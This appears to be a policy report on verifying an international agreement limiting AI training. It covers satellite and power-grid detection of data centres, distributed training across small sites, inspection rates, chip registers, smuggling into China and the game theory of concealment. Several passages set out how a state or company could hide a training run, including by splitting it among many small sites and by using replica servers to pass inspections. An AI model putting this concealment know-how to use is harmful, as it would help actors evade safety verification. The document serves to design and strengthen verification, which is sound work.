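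Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is actively concealing them, and that detection falls sharply below that size. With concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. At the speed given above, 100,000 chips could perform the computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra in about four and a half months. However, intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than any published study has.

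Some sites are easier for satellites to find during construction than afterwards. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. It finds this technically feasible but very demanding, mainly because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Satellites would probably show the construction, especially if investigators were also tracking supplies, but the finished site would be much harder to find. By contrast, an ordinary industrial building attracts little attention during construction but may be easier to detect once it is running. If an agreement starts after such sites are built, it will be too late to watch their construction.

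Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, so they fail to identify sites below roughly the same size. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, which may help with an underground site. They have to be close to it, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for a search.

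Electricity records provide independent evidence. A data centre draws a large load day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they close. But a steady 10 MW load does not show that a site is used for AI. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. At 1 MW, cold stores and large hospitals also have similar loads. The method requires the utility's cooperation, and it misses any site that generates its own power.

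Power data is even less useful for finding sites run by a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers clusters of 5,000 H100s. Each cluster needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which the paper judges too little for power records to be of much use. It says a state that had the chips could probably hide each cluster. It also notes that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more, so a state may have plenty of electricity that never passes through a civilian meter.

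Power meters are more informative at sites that inspectors already know about. During training, chips alternate roughly once a second between heavy computation and lighter work while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It could expose an operator who declared that a data centre was serving customers but secretly trained a model there. However, it only helps check declarations and does not help inspectors find undeclared sites.

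### Records and informants

Building permits, company reports and local news can lead investigators to a data centre before they look at any satellite image. Epoch AI uses these sources to map the largest sites. Its *Google Omaha*, for example, uses satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about chips to estimate that one site in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites that Epoch AI had located held 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips.

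Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. Still, the gap shows how much computing a careful public search can miss, even when few owners have a reason to conceal it. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that sites below 100 MW could together provide a significant amount of computing. Even a thorough study of a building may not show who is using it, and sales records can identify a chip's owner without giving the chip's location.

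These records exist because planning offices publish permits and companies report to investors. A government can classify the permits and the reports. Intelligence agencies can search without its permission, but intercepting communications, as they usually do, may not help them much with AI, because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. The traffic in and out can be modest and irregular.

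Tracking researchers may be easier than finding the computing sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. An agency could monitor who hires them, and inspectors could interview them. Tracking people becomes less useful as AI systems take over the research, because a copy of a model is much harder to follow than a person.

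Human sources can reveal sites of any size, though a small project gives them fewer chances to do so. No known method can reliably find every cluster of fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on clusters that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test them.

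Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes asylum for informants and their families, since a reward is worth little to someone who cannot leave the country.

The chance that insiders expose a secret site depends on how likely each of them is to report it. Suppose 100 people know about a site, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it within two years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the true figure can be far lower. It had tens of thousands of employees and stayed secret for fourteen years, which implies fewer than one senior defection per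 100,000 employee-years. At that rate, 100 people would have at most a 0.2% chance of exposing the site in two years. Many Soviet employees did not know what the work was for, so this rate understates how likely informed people are to talk, but the gap between the two estimates is enormous.

An inspection can endanger an informant. If only five people have access to a site and inspectors arrive soon after one of them has sent a confidential report, the managers will have a short list of suspects. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose adding random noise to the count of reports about each organisation before choosing which one to audit, so that any one report can change the probability of a given sequence of audits by at most δ. The organisation's chance of correctly guessing whether somebody filed that report can then rise by at most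 δ/2.

With δ at 0.1, the organisation gains at most five percentage points. But a single report can then raise the chance of a visit by at most ten percentage points, which is a serious drawback when a secret laboratory has only one willing informant. The method seems better suited to ordinary misconduct at known companies, where several reports may build up.

On-site inspection can resolve cases that the other methods cannot, provided inspectors visit the right place. An inspector in the room can recognise a single rack of AI chips, so there is practically no minimum size for a site to be detectable. Inspection requires the state's consent, either in the treaty or at the time of the visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this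 right. The member requesting an inspection must also know which building to name, and the number of possible buildings grows quickly once a developer can divide a training run among many of them.

### Training on many small sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different portions of the data and combine their corrections to the model after each step. Developers put the chips in one building because these exchanges need very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent, for example every 50 steps instead of every step. Each site trains its own copy of the model between exchanges. The sites then share their net changes, average them and continue from the result.

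But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of the progress each has made. The loss tends to grow with the number of sites. A small site's limited memory also restricts the size of the model unless several sites share one copy, which requires more communication.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate these losses under deliberately difficult conditions. Each site has no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. The sites communicate over an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and the developer has about two years. The table's last column shows the size of an efficient single-site run that would produce an equally good model.

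| Run (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A small company could therefore afford to exceed the lowest limit in the draft treaty. Many larger companies could afford to exceed the European threshold, at about three times the cost of doing the work in a single place. But the run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than a hundred times as much as the run of 10²⁵, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from an efficient run a fifth of the size.

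The larger estimates go well beyond what anyone has publicly tried. The biggest published distributed training run, for Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman took the main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended them to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman is confident that distributed training can pass the existing thresholds, but is much less sure of the precise figures at the top of the range. Some assumptions, such as an unlimited supply of good training data, also favour the secret developer.

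*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear whether training with so little communication between sites can keep up with the most advanced models, but warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also discusses Mueller's more sceptical view that governing AI computing would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. That view seems too strong while advanced training still depends on specialised chips. Rahman points out that a run spread over many sites wastes computation, so it needs more of those chips than a run in one place and is harder to conceal from anyone counting them.

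Rahman's work has led to one change in the draft treaty. The registration limit originally covered only computing speed, but some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site under the limit could hold a surprisingly large model. The treaty's designers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, as the institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains. Rahman estimates that this raises the cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half and requires roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The extra sites would involve more purchases, more rented rooms and more people who might report the project.

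### How many inspections a search would need

Small sites may be invisible to satellites, but they still use electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes, which practically rules out running them in a house. A site with its own commercial meter would also look odd, because its load hardly changes between day and night. In one sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a load that steady in a typical month.

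Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. Sacramento's utility helped police search for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and the utility reduced theft by more than 80% with smart meters and measurements on its own lines. The Canadian case is an imperfect precedent because the utility was looking for stolen power. A secret site on the premises of a larger business that pays the whole bill would not show up as theft.

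Parshall therefore considers what inspectors could do about sites inside larger businesses, assuming that a utility would notice a new load unless the host used at least five times as much electricity as the secret site. For a 16-chip site, that leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States, of which the developer needs about 130 to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. At 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the 2,096 chips in 131 sites perform about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 740 days. The small excess over 10²⁶ covers the losses from spreading the work across sites.

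This is far fewer than Rahman's estimate of 4,706 sites, mainly because Parshall assumes a connection ten times as fast and no memory limit. The lower figure is more cautious for planning inspections because inspectors would have fewer sites to find.

Suppose inspectors choose hosts at random and visit *k* of the *N* possible ones. A given secret site escapes with probability 1 − *k*/*N*. If there are *S* secret sites, the chance that all of them escape is about

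(1 − *k*/*N*)ˢ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

*k* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*S*))

With 131 sites, 0.05^(1/131) is about 0.977, so inspectors must visit about 2.3% of the hosts. That comes to roughly 5,300 visits over two years, or 2,649 a year by Parshall's unrounded figure. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could easily manage this many.

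Inspectors need so few visits because finding any one of the 131 sites is enough. Smaller runs are much harder to catch because they use fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13, so inspectors have to visit about 21% of the hosts, or 24,112 a year, which is nine times as many visits. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that now takes 131 sites will take only 13 in about two years.

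The figures above also assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If only half of such visits succeed, the number of inspections needed usually doubles. It more than doubles when there are one or two secret sites, because inspectors may have to return to places they have already checked. The next table gives Parshall's results for three sizes of site.

| Run (FLOP) | Chips per site | Sites needed | Inspections a year if every visit succeeds | Inspections a year if half succeed |
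|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 16 | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁵ | 128 | 2 | 8,239 | 23,464 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 1,525 |
| 10²⁶ | 16 | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁶ | 128 | 18 | 1,627 | 3,254 |
| 10²⁶ | 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 1,525 |

The largest sites are the easiest to search for, because fewer than a thousand American businesses use enough electricity to hide one. But each row of the table applies only if inspectors know what size of site they are looking for. If they don't, the annual figures for a 95% chance of finding a site rise to 6,748 for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and 39,966 for 10²⁵.

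The electricity screen is another weak point. Parshall tested the simplest version, which flags any customer whose monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. It missed 17 to 26% of the simulated sites at customers it should have caught. Adding those customers back to the pool of possible hosts multiplies the inspections needed for 16-chip sites by 1.9. If half of the visits also fail, finding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,000 inspections a year, and finding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 92,000, roughly three times as many as OSHA conducts.

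Better instruments might miss fewer sites, since training produces a regular pulse in a site's power use, but false alarms are the obstacle. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, and a detector that gave one false alarm a day on each would produce six million a month. Parshall does not yet have a method nearly accurate enough for a national search.

Rushing would do little to help a developer avoid discovery. Finishing in one year instead of two takes twice as many sites, but inspectors who keep to the same annual rate have half as long to find one. The two effects nearly cancel, so the chance that inspectors find at least one site before the run ends stays at about 95%.

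However, finding one site does not stop the others. Newer forms of distributed training can continue after losing several sites, so Rahman recommends that inspectors use evidence from the first discovery to plan coordinated visits to the rest. People may also expose the project before an inspector reaches it. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two full-time technicians could maintain all 131. Few technicians would therefore need to keep the secret, but 131 businesses would also be hosting the equipment, and their electricians, internet providers and building staff might wonder what it was.

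### When the government is hiding the sites

Parshall's result applies to a government searching its own territory and trusting the data from its own grid, and it excludes sites that generate their own power. Under those conditions, a private group would find it very hard to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States, and somewhat easier to hide one of 10²⁵.

None of this applies to a state hiding its own programme. Such a state can alter the meter readings, put the chips on military bases and decide which buildings its inspectors visit. Its treaty partners would receive electricity data from the government they suspected, and they would get far fewer visits. Rahman cites as a precedent the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 nuclear inspections each a year. If foreign inspectors made 18 random visits a year to the 235,000 possible hosts, they would have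 about a 2% chance of finding any of 131 secret sites in two years.

Rahman rates the main countermeasures separately for private groups and states. Whistleblower programmes rate high against private groups but low against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach or protect people in another country. Challenge inspections rate medium against both. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the record of late defections from state weapons programmes.

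A state would not need to spread its chips as thinly as a private group would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each data centre would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Even if dividing the chips made a training run 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it. The paper therefore recommends putting more effort into tracking chips than into searching for buildings, because a state that can hide a data centre still has to get the chips.

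## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Very few companies can make AI chips, and they operate openly under the laws of a handful of states. Supply controls put the legal duty on the seller, so they can restrict a project even if nobody outside it knows it exists.

Suppose an outsider orders 20,000 chips through a trading company. The manufacturer must ask where the chips will go and refuse the order unless the buyer accepts monitoring at that location. To keep the project secret, the buyer has to deceive the seller or find another source.

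### From the factory to the data centre

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply the data. Both sit on an interposer, a base whose dense wiring connects them. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, but other companies make most of the parts.

The table follows a chip through the supply chain, using Koopmanschap and Barten's account of the main suppliers. The last column shows where an agreement could apply a check.

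| Stage | Main companies | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Export licence and a record of each machine's location |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan); SMIC in China | Inspectors compare silicon wafers used with working and scrapped dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US); CXMT in China | Separate count of memory sold, to compare with finished chips |
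| Packaging and testing | Mainly TSMC | Serial number and first entry in a register |
| Server assembly and sale | Nvidia, Supermicro, Dell and others | Both parties report each transfer; no sale to unmonitored sites |
| Installation | Mainly large cloud companies | Inspectors check serial numbers on arrival and at later visits |

Ownership at the end of the supply chain is also fairly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

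Inspectors can compare a chip maker's accounts with those of its memory suppliers. Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the memory companies report selling 8.8 million stacks for it and the packaging plant reports a million finished chips, the missing stacks are enough for another 100,000 chips. Some stacks will have been wasted in packaging, but the plant should be able to show inspectors the scrap. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a rough public version of this check, which converts chip sales into the memory, packaging and wafers the chips would have used and compares the totals with estimates of supply.

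Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be technically sufficient today to track every new chip, refuse transfers outside the agreement and halt any factory that inspectors cannot track. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could be serious. For example, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to give inspectors access to two of the world's most valuable companies.

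### How many chips are missing

A register could produce a balance much like the one nuclear inspectors calculate for uranium:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

No register of who owns AI chips exists, so Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public estimates. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

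These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group found it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That implies a total of around 20 million H100-equivalents. This one mistake was as large as the entire quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten consider missing, so these accounts are rough.

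The number of missing chips gives a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, but that limit is very high. A million H100s running at 40% of their maximum 8-bit speed could perform the computation estimated for GPT-6 Astra in about two weeks.

The largest real hidden cluster is probably far smaller than this limit, because the missing chips are likely to belong to many owners, most of whom have never announced what they bought. But the limit could also be too low, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are or who uses them. The sites that Epoch AI has mapped hold about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, so more than 12 million have a known owner but no mapped location. A company could move 100,000 of those to a secret site without changing the count.

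Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. If 5% of that output also goes untraced, the untraced total will more than double in a year.

### Nuclear suppliers and the Khan network

Governments have tried to control nuclear supplies since the 1970s. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common rules for selling reactors, enrichment equipment and related materials. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, they extended the rules to dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which also have ordinary industrial uses.

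Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around these controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and took home centrifuge designs and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan then bought components from European companies piece by piece, often choosing items that were not yet on a control list.

From about 1987, Khan's network sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Its members ordered parts from workshops in several countries, shipped them through Dubai and misrepresented their purpose. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge components for Libya, though its managers apparently believed they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship carrying some of these parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.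 Khan confessed on television two months later, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

The network operated for about 16 years, longer than most of the hidden programmes it supplied. But once intelligence agencies penetrated it, they learned about several customers at once. Trade in controlled goods leaves invoices and shipping records and involves middlemen who may talk, so supply controls can help find secret programmes as well as deny them equipment. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state, whatever treaties it had joined, to maintain export controls on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

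A chip smuggler could copy Khan's front companies and transit ports, but copying the Malaysian factory would be much harder. An engineering workshop can make many centrifuge parts from stolen drawings, but making a Blackwell chip from stolen drawings would still require TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. A secret chip factory may become feasible if much simpler chips can someday produce dangerous models, though they expect that such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

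### What smugglers have got past export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the best available test of whether governments can keep chips from a determined buyer, although they are national policy rather than an arms control agreement.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and about 66 times the size of the smallest site satellites can reliably find. Smuggling may also explain much of Koopmanschap and Barten's missing million, since their figure of 1.12 million for China is close to Epoch AI's estimate of what China bought legally or made itself.

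Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which described about 282,000 H100-equivalents as missing or allegedly diverted, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the quantity each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

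The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but both rest on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected around 25% of smuggling (plausibly 10% to 80%), based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have innocent explanations, and no court has ruled on most of the allegations.

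Other evidence also points to smuggling. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth only about $13.4 million, which shows how little of this trade appears openly in public records.

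On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the Supermicro case. They allege that Shao used front companies to conceal orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China. If the allegation is true, inspectors who count servers without checking that they are real can find that the count matches the register while the chips are in another country.

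These figures may overstate how many chips would leak under an agreement that China had joined. Reselling controlled American chips is not illegal in China, so dealers can advertise them. Chinese police could close that market if their government wanted them to. This would make it harder for private groups to obtain chips, but it would not stop a Chinese state programme from buying them.

### Chips that report where they are

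Replica servers would be less useful if each chip had to prove its identity. A chip can hold a private cryptographic key and use it to sign replies to messages from servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within about 100*t* kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds is at most about 800 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Beijing. Delays can only make a chip appear farther away than it is.

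Location verification can usually confirm which region a chip is in, but not which building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* regards this as partly an advantage, because an operator need not reveal the exact site. It says the main security problem is theft of the chip's private key, since a smuggler could put the stolen key in another device and have it answer from an approved country. A chip that never connects to the internet cannot answer at all, in which case the register would show which owner to question but not where the chip had gone.

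The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering including in the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him they could track the chips.

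The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" audits would satisfy the text, and that predictable visits would give an owner time to move the evidence. The requirement also covers only chips that go abroad. An arms control agreement would need the same rule for chips inside the United States, because an American company or agency could hide a programme too.

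### Chips that China makes itself

A state with its own chip factories can avoid foreign sellers altogether. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's latest chips, so their combined computing power is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce.

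Even these chips depend heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026, and a memory shortage is already limiting production. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, probably cannot make circuits as advanced as TSMC's this decade. These restrictions have held back China's production considerably, even though China never agreed to them.

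For a threshold agreement, however, the test is whether a state can make enough chips to cross the threshold, regardless of how its output compares with Nvidia's. If China diverted 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, it would have about 8,800 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 17 days and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five and a half months. The real times would be longer because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, but a state running a secret programme might be able to wait.

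A Chinese register would therefore have to begin inside the factories, where the state could understate the yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a factory uses enough wafers for 3 million chips and reports that half of them work. If the true share is 55%, it has 150,000 unregistered chips. Inspectors could insist on counting and destroying the rejects, and could check the total against memory production. But in China the memory companies answer to the same government, so the two sets of accounts would not be fully independent.

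Supply controls also last only as long as the selling governments want them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could manufacture that year. The nuclear suppliers also made an exception in 2008, when they allowed civilian nuclear trade with India, which has never joined the NPT.

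### What a register would miss

Millions of chips will already be in use when any register begins. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most of them when the agreement starts, and argue that finding the rest would be a one-time task if no new chips could go unregistered. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through a combination of sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work and challenge inspections. But many older chips lack the security features needed to prove their location, and some will have passed through several owners.

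A hidden stock of chips can become more useful even as some of the chips fail, so waiting for them to wear out would not solve the problem. Suppose a group hides 10,000 chips and 10% fail every year. After three years it has about 7,300. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, those 7,300 can do what would have taken about 197,000 at the start. This fall in computing needs also weakens controls on new chips, because a shipment small enough to escape notice becomes more useful every year.

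An outsider may not need to own any chips, because it may be able to rent them. Chinese companies can generally rent American chips in other countries under current US rules, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include this computing. A register would show these chips in an approved building with their rightful owner. To close this gap, cloud companies would have to find out who their customers are and what they are running. Ordinary gaming cards are another possible source of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and including them would mean registering equipment in millions of homes.

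Models that anyone can download are even harder to control, because their developers have already done most of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model and published the weights. It then turned V3 into R1, a much better reasoner, with only about 147,000 more chip-hours, roughly 5% of the original number. An outsider who starts from a published model can also skip the initial training.

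Sixteen H100 chips, few enough to stay unregistered under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, could reach the treaty's limit on further training of an existing model in about three months with 8-bit arithmetic. No supplier can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. Chip controls would still restrict how many copies an outsider could run at once and make it harder to train a much stronger model from scratch. The danger from a small modified model depends largely on what developers have already published. An agreement that controlled chips but allowed the release of ever stronger weights would therefore give outsiders a better starting point each year.

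## When concealment pays

Searches and chip controls make a hidden programme more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but some governments and companies will still be able to hide one. Whether they do depends on what they would gain, what they would lose if discovered, and how likely they think discovery is.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a member is deciding whether to hide a training run above the threshold, and set the value of complying at zero. The member gains *G* if nobody finds the run and loses *L* if somebody does. With a detection probability of *P*, hiding the run is worth on average

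(1 − *P*)*G* − *PL*

Concealment pays when this is greater than zero, which happens when

*P* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives this condition for arms control treaties in general. *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty) uses the same kind of game theory to plan inspections. The condition assumes a risk-neutral actor, one that cares only about the average result. A cautious leader might comply at a lower *P*, while one who expects to lose power anyway might gamble at a higher *P*.

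| Gain if undetected | Detection probability needed to deter | Share of hidden programmes inspectors can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the penalty | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
| 19 times the penalty | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| 99 times the penalty | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

By the same condition, the smallest penalty that deters is *G*(1 − *P*)/*P*. A government with a 95% chance of finding a private group's hidden sites needs a penalty of about a nineteenth of the gain. Foreign inspectors who make 18 random visits a year have about a 2% chance, so they would need a penalty about 49 times the gain. If the gain is a lead in AI, it is hard to think of a penalty that large.

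*P* also has to be the chance of catching someone who is trying to avoid inspectors. Avenhaus applies a similar calculation to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty should be enough to deter fare-dodging. The actual frequency of checks roughly matched the theory, but the fines covered only about half the cost of employing inspectors, partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. A state with a secret data centre would study its inspectors at least as carefully.

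### Discovery after the model is finished

The basic calculation leaves out the timing of discovery. Avenhaus also models a breach whose value grows steadily until it is found. An inspection at the end of the year is certain to find it. Without an earlier inspection, the penalty has to exceed a full year's gain. One reliable inspection during the year halves the necessary penalty. If the state cannot tell when that inspection happens, the penalty need only be about 37% of a year's gain.

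This model suits a plant that produces a little more plutonium every month. A half-trained AI model may be worth much less than a finished one, and its owner can copy the finished one in hours. Most of the gain therefore comes at the end of training, and inspectors have to find the project before then to prevent that gain.

Past weapons programmes suggest that discovery during a secret training run might be unlikely. Those programmes stayed hidden for a median of six years, which would correspond to about an 11% chance of discovery each year if the chance were constant. At that rate, the chance of discovery during a ten-month training run would be only about 9%. It would reach about 90% over twenty years, long after the model was finished.

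The risk of late discovery can still deter if a penalty follows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that others find a project before it is finished, an 80% chance that they find it afterwards, and a 10% chance that they never do. The penalty needed to deter the project depends on what happens if others find it after it is finished.

| After late discovery, the owner | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|
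| Loses the gain and pays the penalty | 0.11 times the gain |
| Keeps the gain but pays the penalty | Equal to the gain |
| Keeps the gain and escapes the penalty | 9 times the gain |

The total chance of detection is 90% in every row, but the necessary penalty varies by a factor of 81.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) compares how long detection takes with how long a rival has to respond. In its model, two countries have paused AI development, and one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. The leader must detect the restart and resume its own development within that time.

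Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to a mutual pause, 3.2 to a successful secret advance and 1.0 to an open race. A country that cheats therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5. By the condition above, cheating brings no average gain once the probability of detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. That is encouragingly low, but at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

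The time the follower needs to catch up also shrinks during the pause, from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, because both countries keep installing chips. Inspectors then have to work at more than twice the original rate to keep the same chance of finding a hidden programme in time. In Gan's example, this becomes too expensive for the two countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while a two-month delay in restarting development shortens it to about 11 months.

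Gan chose these values for illustration, on the assumption that even a temporary lead is decisive. In the same model, the original leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends. The dates are therefore a poor guide to how long a real agreement would last, but any agreement that allowed chip stocks to grow would leave less time to respond as they grew.

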